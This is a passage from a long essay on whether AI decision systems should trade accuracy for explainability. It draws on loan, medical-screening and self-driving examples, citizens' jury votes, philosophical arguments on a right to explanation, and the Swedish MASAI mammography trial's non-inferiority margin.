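There are partial exceptions for images. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe a network that classifies breast lesions almost as accurately as the best models by comparing parts of a scan with typical examples it learned in training. They point out that "interpretable" has a different meaning here. A radiologist can see which examples the network used, and the comparison resembles her own reasoning, but she can't follow how the network calculated their similarity to the scan.

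No interpretable model can do everything that a general-purpose language model does, so the bank has no interpretable equivalent to compare with its agent, which reads forty pages of the nurse's statements and payslips. The bank could instead have the language model extract her income, debts and missed payments, and have a scorecard make the decision. A loan officer could check each extracted figure against the file. The scorecard would ignore any other useful information in the file, but the bank could measure how much accuracy this loses by running both set-ups on old applications.

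### Publishing the price

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would have to decide what "equally well" means, and the ban wouldn't apply if the black box were slightly better. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The report wouldn't determine which model the organisation uses, but it would show the public how much accuracy, if any, the organisation gains by using the black box.

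Such a report would need to be based on a large enough test. Suppose the bank reports that its black box classified 89% of 1,000 past borrowers correctly and a scorecard classified 88% correctly. If the models disagreed on 90 borrowers, the black box was right on 50 of them and the scorecard on 40. Even if the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

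Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and argue that some choices between them don't require moral judgement. If a simple model is just as accurate, choosing it sacrifices no accuracy. If scientists want predictions of protein structures that they will then check by experiment, accuracy is clearly more important. Neither case applies to a bank with a real gap of one percentage point between a scorecard and a more accurate black box. With the scorecard, the bank makes 100 more wrong decisions in every 10,000, but with the black box it makes decisions that its own staff can't follow.

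### What two citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that researchers asked to make this trade-off in early 2019. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members of the British public and met for five days. The organisers selected the jurors to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. According to the Jefferson Center, which helped to run the juries, the jurors heard one expert argue for performance and another for explainability.

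The jurors considered four uses of AI, and for each of them chose between three systems.

| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
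| Deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer rehabilitation | 42% | 36% | 22% |

For stroke diagnosis, jurors thought that saving lives came first, and that an explanation was little use if the diagnosis was wrong. Doctors don't usually explain how they diagnose a stroke, and jurors had heard that few patients ask. For kidney transplants, jurors wanted to avoid wasting organs on poor matches. One group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out.

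Jurors saw less value in extra accuracy for hiring decisions, because there may be no single best person for a job. They also thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help an offender change, and would make it easier to find bias in the data and challenge an unfair decision. Some doubted that any AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend. Others disagreed, because police officers can be biased too and a more accurate system might protect the public better.

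These reasons suggest that people value explanations most when they can act on them and when the right answer is open to dispute. The nurse's case falls in between. She can act on an explanation by asking for a smaller loan, but whether a borrower repays is much less open to dispute than whether someone is the best candidate for a job.

The criminal justice vote is less decisive than it looks. The fully explained system got the most votes, 15 out of 36, but not a majority. If the eight jurors who chose the most accurate system had the middle option as their second choice, the middle option would have beaten the fully explained system 21 to 15 in a two-way vote. If the 15 who chose the fully explained system also had the middle option as their second choice, it would have beaten the most accurate system 28 to 8.

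Some jurors who voted for an unexplained system still saw value in explanations. Thirteen of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for kidney patients to receive one, but only three voted for a system that would provide even a partial explanation. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) uses this kind of ambivalence to argue that the findings could have been different and that explanations can take other forms.

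### How far to trust the result

The organisers invented the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so the votes don't show that anyone has to trade off accuracy and transparency in practice. Rudin's three rules suggest that criminal courts may not have to.

The sample of 36 jurors was small, and they influenced one another because they deliberated together. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly, six to each system. The witnesses also differed between uses. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke patients, but for the other two they heard from people who would use the system, not from a rejected applicant or a person accused of a crime.

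A later experiment, reported in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), found a much weaker version of the same pattern. In it, 468 people chose a system for an organisation to use. The fully transparent system was right 75% of the time, the partly transparent one 85% and the opaque one 95%. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, lending or criminal justice. But the coefficients of the statistical model imply that, in one version of the experiment, only about 41% would choose the opaque system in medicine, compared with 27% in lending. Together, the system's use and the other conditions varied in the experiment explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. People inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who like exploring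 technology tended to choose transparency.

The jurors had five days and expert witnesses, while Hunsicker and colleagues' participants took about seven minutes on average and imagined themselves as buyers rather than patients. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, in which people put accuracy first when the stakes were high. High stakes alone can't explain the juries' votes, since a criminal charge is serious but accuracy got its lowest support there.

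People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it. Hunsicker and colleagues asked people to give up 20 percentage points for full transparency, which is a large loss. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the explainable boosting machine was only about 3.5 points less accurate than the best opaque model, and someone who refuses to give up 20 points might willingly accept a loss that small.

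### What a majority can justify

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields. The juries are reasonable evidence for this because the jurors had time to learn and argue. Their views also informed guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI.

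But the votes were about explanations for the people a decision affects. A hospital that gives patients no explanation might still need one for the engineers who look for faults. Jurors themselves noted that people can't improve a system if they can't question it.

A majority also has less authority when the harm falls on other people. Suppose nine in ten of the bank's customers prefer the black box because fewer defaults mean lower interest rates. Most of them will get their loans and never need an explanation. Those who need one most are the people the bank wrongly refuses, and if the model is accurate, they will be too few to win almost any vote. The Court of Justice ruled that the woman refused a €10 phone contract was entitled to an explanation without asking how many other customers wanted one.

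## Is a reliable system acceptable if nobody can explain it?

Most of the jurors in Manchester and Coventry were willing to leave stroke diagnosis and kidney matching to a system that gave no explanation, because it was more accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether greater accuracy is a good enough reason. Some think people may use a black box once they have shown that it is reliable. Others think institutions owe an explanation to the people they make decisions about, even if explaining wouldn't improve any decision. Both sides rely on testable factual claims and on moral claims about what people owe one another.

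### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accuracy in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and the reason it works is still uncertain. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London's argument is roughly this:

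1. Doctors should do what is best for their patients' health.
2. Where nobody understands the causes of a disease well, careful testing is a better guide to what works than an explanation.
3. So in those areas, doctors shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation.

London expects more from a structural engineer, who knows enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. In medicine, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

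London's claim that testing is a better guide than theory is a factual one, and the history of medicine supports it. Whether doctors should consider anything besides health is a moral question. Even if they should consider only health, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Designers then have a reason to build the interpretable one, because a black box can't help patients if doctors ignore it. A hospital could check which kind helps patients more by giving doctors each kind and comparing their patients' outcomes.

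A harder case for London's view is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was accurate, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered those with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

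London replies that the network predicted deaths under normal care well, and that the mistake would be to use it for another job without testing it for that job. He is right, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions for asthma patients matched what happened to them. A trial in which the network allocated beds might have revealed it, but possibly only after patients had died. Someone who could read the model would have noticed the odd rating for asthma beforehand.

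### Trust based on a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff could trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses without being able to follow its calculations. They would need four kinds of evidence that it was reliable:

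- tests of its results against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results don't come from some quirk of the model
- a history of where it has succeeded and failed
- the judgement of experts

The reliabilist standard demands more than a high score on a test. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail the standard because experts know that face shape isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

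Durán and Jongsma argue only that doctors can be justified in believing a black box, not that this belief alone justifies acting on it. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors who accept this result and put safety first may still act differently. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find this limit on the claim helpful but still see reasons for fear. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

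Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would solve the problem. If a second program explains the black box, people need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a problem for post-hoc explanations, but not for a scorecard, which a loan officer can read directly. The objection is also hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If a good track record is enough to justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, it should also be enough for an opaque program that explains diagnoses.

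A more serious problem is that a track record describes the past. Suppose the bank's loan model is right about 95% of salaried borrowers and 65% of self-employed ones. If 80% of the bank's past borrowers were salaried, its overall accuracy was:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%

If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and half of its new applicants are self-employed, accuracy falls to 80%, although nobody has changed the model. The bank may not find out until those borrowers have had time to default. It could have spotted the risk by measuring accuracy separately for employed and self-employed borrowers, but only if someone had thought to divide them that way. An explanation showing that the model relied heavily on regular monthly pay might have given them the idea.

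Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends on where people use a system. They note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. If so, researchers could find out how much explanation a particular system needs by studying how it performs in use.

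### Accurate advice and worse decisions

The effect on joint decisions is central to Buijsman's argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and argues that they still favour explanations:

1. What matters is the quality of the final decisions.
2. In high-stakes uses, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output.
3. Without explanations, people often use accurate advice badly and find it hard to correct mistakes.
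4. So outcomes give people a reason to want explanations.

Good evidence shows that people can fail to benefit from accurate advice. Buijsman cites an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. Too much trust also causes problems. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time.

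These experiments show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that in several studies, common kinds of explanation made little or no difference. He replies that those explanations didn't help people predict the system's outputs either, so they probably didn't give people any real understanding of it. That may be true, but his claim can't be tested if every explanation that fails to help is dismissed as not a proper one. His better evidence comes from a few studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. This matches the logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where readers could check the argument themselves.

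Explanations might also help engineers fix faults. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause of that mistake is easy to guess, but most mistakes have less obvious causes. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause may not help much, because engineers often have few ways to correct a model other than retraining it on different data.

If only outcomes matter, it can also be better to remove the person from the decision. In the hotel experiment, the system would have been right 86% of the time if nobody could have overruled it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

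### Are people any easier to explain?

Defenders of black boxes often point out that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give the best-known version of this argument, which Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out in steps much like these:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
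2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues present evidence that human decisions can be biased and hard to explain. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-dressed young person than to an unshaven, dishevelled one. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Judges are about as susceptible to prejudicial news coverage as jurors, and a judge who has decided what would be fair may then search for a precedent to support it. Yet people seem to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from AI systems. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

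Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but think it should cover the kind of reasons people give one another. If Mary says she is staying at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody expects her to describe her neurons as well. An insurer could similarly explain its model's decision by telling a driver that she would have paid less if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands that go further, such as a British parliamentary committee's view in 2018 that some uses of deep neural networks might have to wait until the networks could be thoroughly explained.

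Studies of human decision-making can test whether AI systems are at least as transparent as people. Whether this would excuse the systems is a moral question, and it isn't obvious that it would. If a loan officer turns away scruffy applicants and then makes up a financial reason, the bank should demand better reasons from her, and her behaviour doesn't justify an opaque model. There may also be moral reasons to treat people and machines differently. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) mentions that people have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency, while machines have no such right.

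Günther and Kasirzadeh's main arguments are about design. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Engineers needed to know that the design allowed a single faulty sensor to cause a disaster. Zerilli and colleagues prefer the kind of explanation that would say the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation would leave out the flaw in the design. Engineers can also change an algorithm's design much more easily than anyone can change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so people should hold algorithms to a higher standard unless there is a good reason not to.

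Their other argument is that some systems have no reasons of the ordinary kind to report. An image-recognition network might detect dogs partly by calculating

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must explain such a system through its design.

The plane crash is good evidence that engineers sometimes need to know how a system works, but weaker evidence against black boxes. The aircraft's system was conventional software, so engineers could find the flaw by examining the design. The dog detector's formula is available too, but reading it wouldn't explain why the network made a mistake. A stricter rule would achieve very little if developers could satisfy it by publishing such formulas.

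### Who is asking, and why?

Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify who needs the explanation. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, distinguishes between the questions that different people have. Using his example of a system that assesses loans, the questions would look like this:

| Person | Question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | What does it do? | Which date format to use, and which output to pass on |
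| Employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? | That a score of 0.794 means a high risk of default |
| Applicant | Why does it do that? | Which facts about her led to the refusal |
| Regulator | Why does it do that? | Whether the model treats a foreign birthplace as a risk |
| Engineer | How does it do that, and where? | Which internal steps to change, and which hardware runs them |

Zednik points out that answering "why" questions often means looking outwards, at the facts in the world that the model's inputs and outputs represent. Only the engineer's questions require looking inside the model. Zerilli and colleagues are mostly thinking of an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down, while Günther and Kasirzadeh are thinking of engineers who have to find a fault. Both can be right, because an applicant doesn't need to know the model's design even if an engineer does.

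In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of a system's overall algorithm. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the machine involved. After the crash in Indonesia, a record of the flight could show that a sensor had sent a false signal, while the design could show why one false signal was enough. If a bank clerk mistyped the nurse's income, a record of the entry would reveal the mistake, but even a perfect account of the algorithm would not.

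A doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis may need only evidence that the system is reliable for patients like hers, but the engineer who has to repair the system when it starts making mistakes needs much more. A hospital could therefore reasonably let doctors rely on a model they can't explain, while refusing to buy one whose faults its supplier can't diagnose or repair.

Zednik's framework identifies the knowledge people need for their roles, but not what anyone owes them. The bank could agree that the nurse needs to know why it refused her in order to challenge the decision, and still deny any duty to help her challenge it.

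### What does the bank owe the nurse?

Whatever the law requires, Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations. She bases it on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. It includes planning ahead to meet the rules and holding people to account afterwards for mistakes or unfair treatment. Her argument has four premises:

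1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with hierarchical institutions that they can't easily avoid.
2. Opacity seriously threatens that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

The explanations she has in mind concern rules. The bank might explain the refusal by telling the nurse that it rejects loans above a certain share of income and that her application exceeded it. It might also justify the rule by saying that borrowers above that level default much more often. The nurse could then ask for a smaller loan, or argue that the rule ignores her secure job.

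How much self-advocacy matters is a moral question. Researchers can test whether opacity prevents it by giving some refused applicants reasons and others none, then comparing how many successfully appeal or reapply. They can also measure the cost of providing explanations, but not whether that cost is tolerable. The argument is stronger for a welfare office or a court than for a bank, because the nurse may be able to borrow elsewhere, though this is less likely if every bank in town buys the same model.

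Buijsman describes several related views. Some philosophers argue that explanations protect people's control over their own lives, and Seth Lazar bases a duty to explain on the legitimacy of power in a democracy. These arguments would apply even if explanations had no effect on decisions. Imagine two banks that refuse exactly the same people, but only one tells applicants the rules. The nurse has the same chance of getting a loan at either bank, so any complaint she has against the secretive one must have another basis. In practice, applicants who know the rules can change their applications, so the two banks' decisions would probably soon differ.

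In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They reject several versions of it, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

### Is explanation a stand-in for something else?

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan made a more practical objection. She argued that words like "interpretability" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. She also argued that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, and would do better to name that purpose and look for the best way to achieve it. According to Buijsman, she considers three purposes.

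One reason to want an explanation is to justify believing the system, and Krishnan thinks evidence of reliability is enough for that. Another is to prevent discrimination. An auditor can compare a model's decisions and errors across groups without knowing how it works, and engineers have ways to correct biased outputs. This is probably Krishnan's best example, because a bank could tell the nurse a true reason for refusing her and still treat nurses worse as a group, which only figures for many applicants would show.

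The remaining purpose is to combine a system's output with a person's own judgement when the two disagree. Krishnan suggests that it may be enough to know which features the system considered. But Buijsman points to experiments in which seeing how important each feature was improved people's decisions little or not at all. Krishnan can accept this result and keep her general approach, since it is a reason to look for a better method.

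Vredenburgh's argument is partly open to the same objection, because she too values explanations as a way to protect something else, and they may not be necessary for that. If the bank had entered the nurse's income wrongly, it could let her inspect and correct her file without explaining the model. It could also publish the model's purpose, the data it uses and its error rates for different groups, which would help people campaign against a bad model. Buijsman has proposed this kind of transparency, but says it does too little for someone who wants to challenge an individual decision. If every figure in the nurse's file is correct but the model treats a debt she has repaid as a sign of risk, she can't dispute that reasoning unless someone tells her about it.

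When the problem is wrong data or unfair treatment of groups, other methods may work better than an explanation, but it is hard to see what could replace one when someone objects to the reasoning. Researchers could plant mistakes and measure how many of them applicants correct with each method. But even if an independent reviewer corrected every mistake automatically, some people would still think the bank owed the nurse its reasons, and no experiment could show they were wrong.

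### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman thinks people need to be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do even when the model is a black box. One AI system for hospitals suggests tests that would show more clearly whether a patient has sepsis, instead of predicting whether she has it. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. In another example, a health insurer's model automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim the insurer rejects can ask an employee for the reasons.

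The nurse's bank could copy the insurer and let its model approve only the safest applications. A loan officer who never saw the scores would decide the others. If the model is better than the officer at the difficult cases, the bank would lose some accuracy on them. The officer would also know that the model hadn't approved the applications she received, which might make her more suspicious of them.

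The nurse would then get her reasons from a person, but Zerilli and colleagues' evidence about people applies to the loan officer too. The officer may have disliked the nurse within seconds, yet sincerely believe she refused her because of the size of the loan. A scorecard would give a more faithful reason. The officer's reason would still be useful, because the nurse could dispute it and the officer would have to defend it or change her decision. This arrangement is good enough if the bank owes the nurse only a reason it is prepared to defend. If it owes her the true cause of the refusal, the arrangement may fail, as would many of the decisions loan officers made before banks had models.

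## How accurate is accurate enough, and who decides?

Reliabilists would let a doctor trust a black box that gives trustworthy results most of the time, but they don't say how much of the time. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, who suffers from it and what people would use instead.

### When the more accurate system does more harm

Suppose a hospital wants a system to pick out patients who need a biopsy, and tests two on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer.

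| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| Y | 80% | 96% | 20 | 36 | 94.4% |

Y is more accurate because it does better on healthy patients, who make up nine tenths of the group. But it misses twice as many cancers. If the hospital considers a missed cancer k times as bad as a false alarm, then

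Harm = k × missed cancers + false alarms

The total is 10k + 90 for X and 20k + 36 for Y, and the two are equal when k is 5.4. A hospital that thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should therefore buy X, despite its lower accuracy. Researchers can find out how much a late diagnosis shortens people's lives and how often biopsies cause complications. These facts should narrow the disagreement over k, but someone still has to weigh one harm against the other.

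The break-even point also depends on who is being tested. In a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, X would miss one cancer and raise 99 false alarms, while Y would miss two and raise about 40. X would be better only if a missed cancer were more than 59 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that chose X for patients with symptoms might reasonably choose Y for screening.

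Many systems give a probability of cancer, p, and leave the user to set a cut-off. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital minimises harm by ordering a biopsy whenever

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 5.4, the cut-off is about 16%. A supplier that sets the cut-off at 50% has in effect set k to 1, which treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

### Inductive risk

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly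 accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do, since the same hypothesis may matter to several decisions with different stakes. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists can accept a hypothesis by the standards of science alone, because accepting it as true differs from acting on it. Rudner had anticipated something like Jeffrey's reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. The hospital faces this problem when it decides whether it has tested the system's calibration well enough to rely on a figure of 12%.

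In 2000, Heather Douglas argued that value judgements also enter much earlier, when researchers classify their evidence. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which tumours were malignant. Counting borderline tumours as malignant makes a false alarm about dioxin more likely, while counting them as benign makes missing a real danger more likely. People preparing data for an AI system face similar decisions, such as whether an ambiguous biopsy counts as cancer or whether a borrower who paid 80 days late counts as a defaulter, and the system's probabilities depend on what they decide.

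Douglas thinks values can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but can't take the place of evidence. For example, an engineer who worries about missed cancers may insist on a larger test, but must not report a lower sensitivity than the test found.

Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 by arguing that scientists can avoid such judgements if they hedge their findings carefully enough. For example, a supplier could report its results twice, counting ambiguous biopsies first as cancer and then as healthy. This works for a few important choices, but developers make hundreds, and no hospital would read the results for every combination. Jeffrey's approach suits the cut-off, which the hospital can set itself. Douglas's argument is harder to avoid for the choices made before the system produced a probability.

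### The Swedish mammography trial

When hospitals consider a new method, they usually want to know whether it is good enough to replace the current one. A non-inferiority trial tests this. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin, which is how much worse than current practice the new method can be and still pass.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme, but radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings. A commercial system gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or more.

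The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the AI method could lead to at most a fifth more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial enrolled 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

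| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, but with so few cancers it could easily be some way off. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. A standard approximation gives the same upper limit:

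0.88 × exp(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 1.18

The AI method passed because its upper confidence limit, 1.18, was below the 1.20 allowed by the 20% margin. With a 15% margin, the cutoff would have been 1.15 and the method would have failed on the same data. In a group of this size, the two margins differ by about five women with interval cancer. The method would have failed even with the 20% margin if both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, 93, because the upper confidence limit would then have been about 1.33.

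Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the women screened with AI in the trial did have fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). But the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces them.

The evidence of higher sensitivity is stronger. By these figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The 76 extra cancers came with only 11 fewer interval cancers, and chance may account for part of that gap. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have come to light later, when they were harder to treat, while some might never have caused any trouble. In an earlier report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues list such overdiagnosis among the side effects still to be assessed. When sensitivity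 is the measure, finding and treating a woman's harmless cancer counts as a success, so choosing that measure also involves a judgement about harm.

### Where a margin comes from

Lång and colleagues justify the 20% margin in half a sentence, by "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". They give no calculation, but the trial's results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI method needed 44% fewer readings, or about 92,000 fewer per 100,000 women screened. The margin allowed up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. At that limit, the programme would have saved about 2,600 readings for each extra interval cancer.

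Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends partly on facts, such as whether the radiologists would use the time to see women with symptoms sooner. A country where those women wait for months might accept it, while one with plenty of radiologists would have little reason to.

Drug regulators expect a more formal argument, which 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration describes in two steps. Researchers first estimate how much good the existing treatment does, because a margin larger than that could let a useless treatment pass. They then judge how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, and often require the new treatment to keep at least half.

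A rough version of this test makes MASAI's margin look generous. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader alone. The margin allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000, or about 80% of the second reader's contribution. A margin that preserved half of that contribution would have been about 12.5%, and the AI method would have failed to meet it. The comparison is imperfect because not every cancer that a second reader finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer. The second reader therefore prevents fewer than 0.44 interval cancers per 1,000, which makes the margin look even more generous.

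A stricter margin also requires a larger trial. If two methods are equally good, the number of women needed to show it is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (ln of the highest ratio allowed)². Tightening the margin from 20% to 15% would require about 70% more women, or 170,000 instead of 100,000. The larger trial would have cost more and taken longer, delaying any benefit to women.

For an early safety check, the researchers also required the AI method to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group. But the threshold was so low that the method could have found two fifths fewer cancers than the radiologists and still passed.

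### Careful, competent or just above average?

Britain has had to make a similar decision about self-driving vehicles. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards. A vehicle might have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
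- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver's record includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so matching it can be a much lower standard than matching a careful driver. Suppose careful drivers have two crashes per million miles, and careless ones, who do a tenth of the driving, have ten. The average is 2.8. A vehicle with 2.4 crashes per million miles would have 14% fewer than the average driver but 20% more than a careful one. If only careful drivers switched to it, there would be more crashes.

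The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the draft standard, reports that everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The Commissions recommended that the law require a minister to publish a standard. The government of the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, passed later, requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

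The phrase comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Courts apply it to what someone did on one occasion, so they have never needed to define it by a crash rate.

In 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to turn the phrase into a standard. Its summary of the responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 replies, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought the standard too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths and because machines don't get distracted. Others thought it struck a reasonable balance between safety and early deployment. A few said nobody could define the standard objectively.

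### What the public workshops found

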